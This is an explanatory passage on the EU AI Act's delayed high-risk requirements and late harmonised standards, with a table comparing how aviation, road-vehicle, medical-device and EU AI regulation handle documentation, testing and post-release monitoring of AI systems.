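The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, mainly because the harmonised standards were late. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the standards by April 2025, but the first, on quality management, reached public comment only that October.

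Companies complained that they could not prepare for requirements whose technical meaning was still unsettled, while digital-rights groups objected that a delay would leave people unprotected. Both complaints are reasonable. No one can test whether data is "sufficiently representative" until someone defines what is sufficient for a given use, and a general quality-management standard will not set that threshold for a stroke detector or a traffic camera.

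The table compares what the regimes ask for. The roads row combines the voluntary standards with American reporting rules, and the EASA row describes proposals.

| Regime | Process records | Methods | Competence | Evidence on the model | Evidence on the whole system | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Requirements, data, training | W-shaped process | Training adapted to AI; expertise of the authority | Tests before and after installation | Safety assessment; tests against requirements | Performance, changes in data, incidents |
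| FAA | As for other aircraft systems | Agreed project by project | As for other aircraft systems | Tests of a frozen model | Safety assessment; aircraft tests | Reports of failures and defects |
| Roads | Hazard analyses, data records | Search for hazardous scenarios; otherwise the company's choice | Safety staff under ISO 26262 | Tests of the detector | Safety case, independent assessment, road tests | Safety indicators, crash reports |
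| FDA | Quality system, change plan | Authorised protocol for retraining | Qualified staff under the quality system | Tests before each update | Evidence for the intended use | Reports of injuries and malfunctions |
| Utah pilot | Physicians' reviews | Supervision in stages | Physicians as reviewers | None reported | Results from the first 500 patients | Weekly sample |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, logs, quality system | Harmonised standards, voluntary | Trained staff, competent overseers | Accuracy, robustness, security | Risk management, conformity assessment | Monitoring plan, incident reports |
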